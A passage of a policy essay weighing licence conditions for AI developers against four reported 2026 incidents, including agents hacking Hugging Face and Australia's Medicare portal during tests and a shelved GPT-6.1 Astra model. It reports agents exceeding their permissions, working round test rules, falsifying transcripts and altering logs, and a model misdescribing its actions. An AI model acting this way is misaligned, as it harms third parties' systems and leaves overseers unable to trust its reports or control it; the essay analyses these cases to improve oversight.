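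The email also went to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). An American licence requiring reports only to an American supervisor would not have guaranteed that Australia heard sooner. The condition should also require the developer to notify the victim, through a contact it has confirmed is reading the messages.

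An inspector could hardly have predicted this particular intrusion. But an inspector could have seen from the agent's settings that it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had access to outside websites, and could have asked for live monitoring. The late report would justify a fine, but suspension would require proof that managers had deliberately delayed it.

### The model OpenAI kept back

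OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes exceeded the scope of its tasks without checking back and did not always describe its actions accurately.

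No record-based condition would have stopped this release. A licence could have required the company to run such tests and report the results truthfully to the supervisor, but to block the release, the supervisor would still have had to decide how much deception was too much.

The tests may have been wrong, since models can misjudge what a test is for. But a false alarm would delay OpenAI's product, while a missed problem could give a very large number of users an agent that exceeds its permissions. Imperfect tests are good enough for a company that chooses to be cautious, but they would be weaker evidence for a regulator forcing an unwilling company to hold a model back.

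A developer that shelves a release can still use the model internally. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants model development to be safe inside the company too but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A model that fails that bar could still write code for OpenAI's engineers. The licence should therefore require the manager who approves such a model for internal use to read the results of the tests it failed and sign for the decision.

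### The answers side by side

| Question | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would a licence cover the developer? | Yes | Yes, but not the test supplier | Yes, in the United States | Yes |
| Which condition did it breach? | Containment of tests, perhaps incident reporting | Containment of tests | Incident reporting, if the definition covers it | None |
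| Could an inspector have seen it beforehand? | Yes, from the incident log | Yes, by checking the internet connection | Only the risky settings | Not from records |
| Is it a ground for suspension? | Yes, limited to hacking tests | No, a warning | Only if managers held back the report | No |
| Did discovery depend on a model evaluation? | No | No | No | Yes |

The row on discovery most strongly supports conditions that rely on records. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach through a security alert and by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. Anthropic found its incidents by reading old test logs, and OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion while reviewing past runs. Both companies began those searches at least partly because of the Hugging Face breach. Under a licence, the supervisor could tell every developer about a serious incident within days and require each to search its own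 records.

Victims were a poor source of warnings. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but Services Australia and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach did not.

### Testing as a licensed activity

At least two of the four events happened during evaluations. The Medicare incident may be a third. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that OpenAI said the access happened during an internal evaluation, but Information Age describes the work only as research into medical spending.

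Developers usually run hacking tests without some of the safeguards on their public products, because they want to measure everything a model can do. A law that required more of these tests would create more chances for an accident, so any testing requirement should come with containment conditions. Someone outside the test team would confirm that the environment is closed, a named person would have the authority to stop the test, and the supervisor would be told of any escape before the test resumed. These conditions would also apply to small developers and outside evaluators, since their tests can reach other people's systems too.

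Test quality also matters. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations, and its creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI concluded that these difficult tasks were a significant reason agents looked for ways around the rules. A developer could remove or repair suspect tasks before a test, and an inspector could check whether it had.

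OpenAI said in its first disclosure (2026) that the strict containment controls it introduced in July slowed its research. The slowdown seems easier to justify for hacking tests than for ordinary research, because these tests are meant to find out whether a model can break into systems.

### Whether inspectors could trust the records

Conditions that rely on records fail if agents can rewrite the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents in the Hugging Face case had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts examined. Greenblatt adds that agents altered some logs within their reach, but that the investigators saw no successful change to the source of the transcripts. The evidence survived, which supports a condition that logs be kept out of every agent's reach.

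About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, so the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. During six days on OpenAI's premises, they used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. An inspector would probably need AI tools for an incident of this size, and someone would have to test how well those tools read the records.

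OpenAI also set the dates and questions that the investigators could examine, and it could redact non-public information. Their scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The account of what staff knew on 27 June and 5 July therefore comes from OpenAI alone. It is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company, but a supervisor should not have to depend on that.

### The limits of hindsight

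The four events are a small and lopsided sample. OpenAI was responsible for three of them and Anthropic for the other, and none involved Google, Meta or xAI. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and trying the conditions on four of those might give different answers.

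The sample also favours incidents that leave records. Three of the events are public because somebody found them in logs or alerts, so they were bound to look like events an inspector could find that way. If an agent sabotaged a model's training without leaving a trace, the incident would not be on the list.

Anyone drafting a condition now also knows which warnings mattered. The alert of 27 June stands out because of what happened in July, but security teams deal with many alerts, and a rule that stopped work after every one would soon lose its supporters. A containment condition written in 2025 might have focused on theft of the weights and not covered tests. None of the four events caused mass harm, so they are weak evidence of how the same conditions would perform in a catastrophe.

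A licence would have changed the companies' behaviour too. Anthropic reviewed its 141,006 runs voluntarily. If each incident it found could have counted towards a suspension, it might have looked less thoroughly, or not at all. Similarly, Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and they write that this affected some of their judgements in drafting and redacting. A supervisor could reduce the problem by treating incidents that a company finds and reports promptly more leniently than those inspectors find first.
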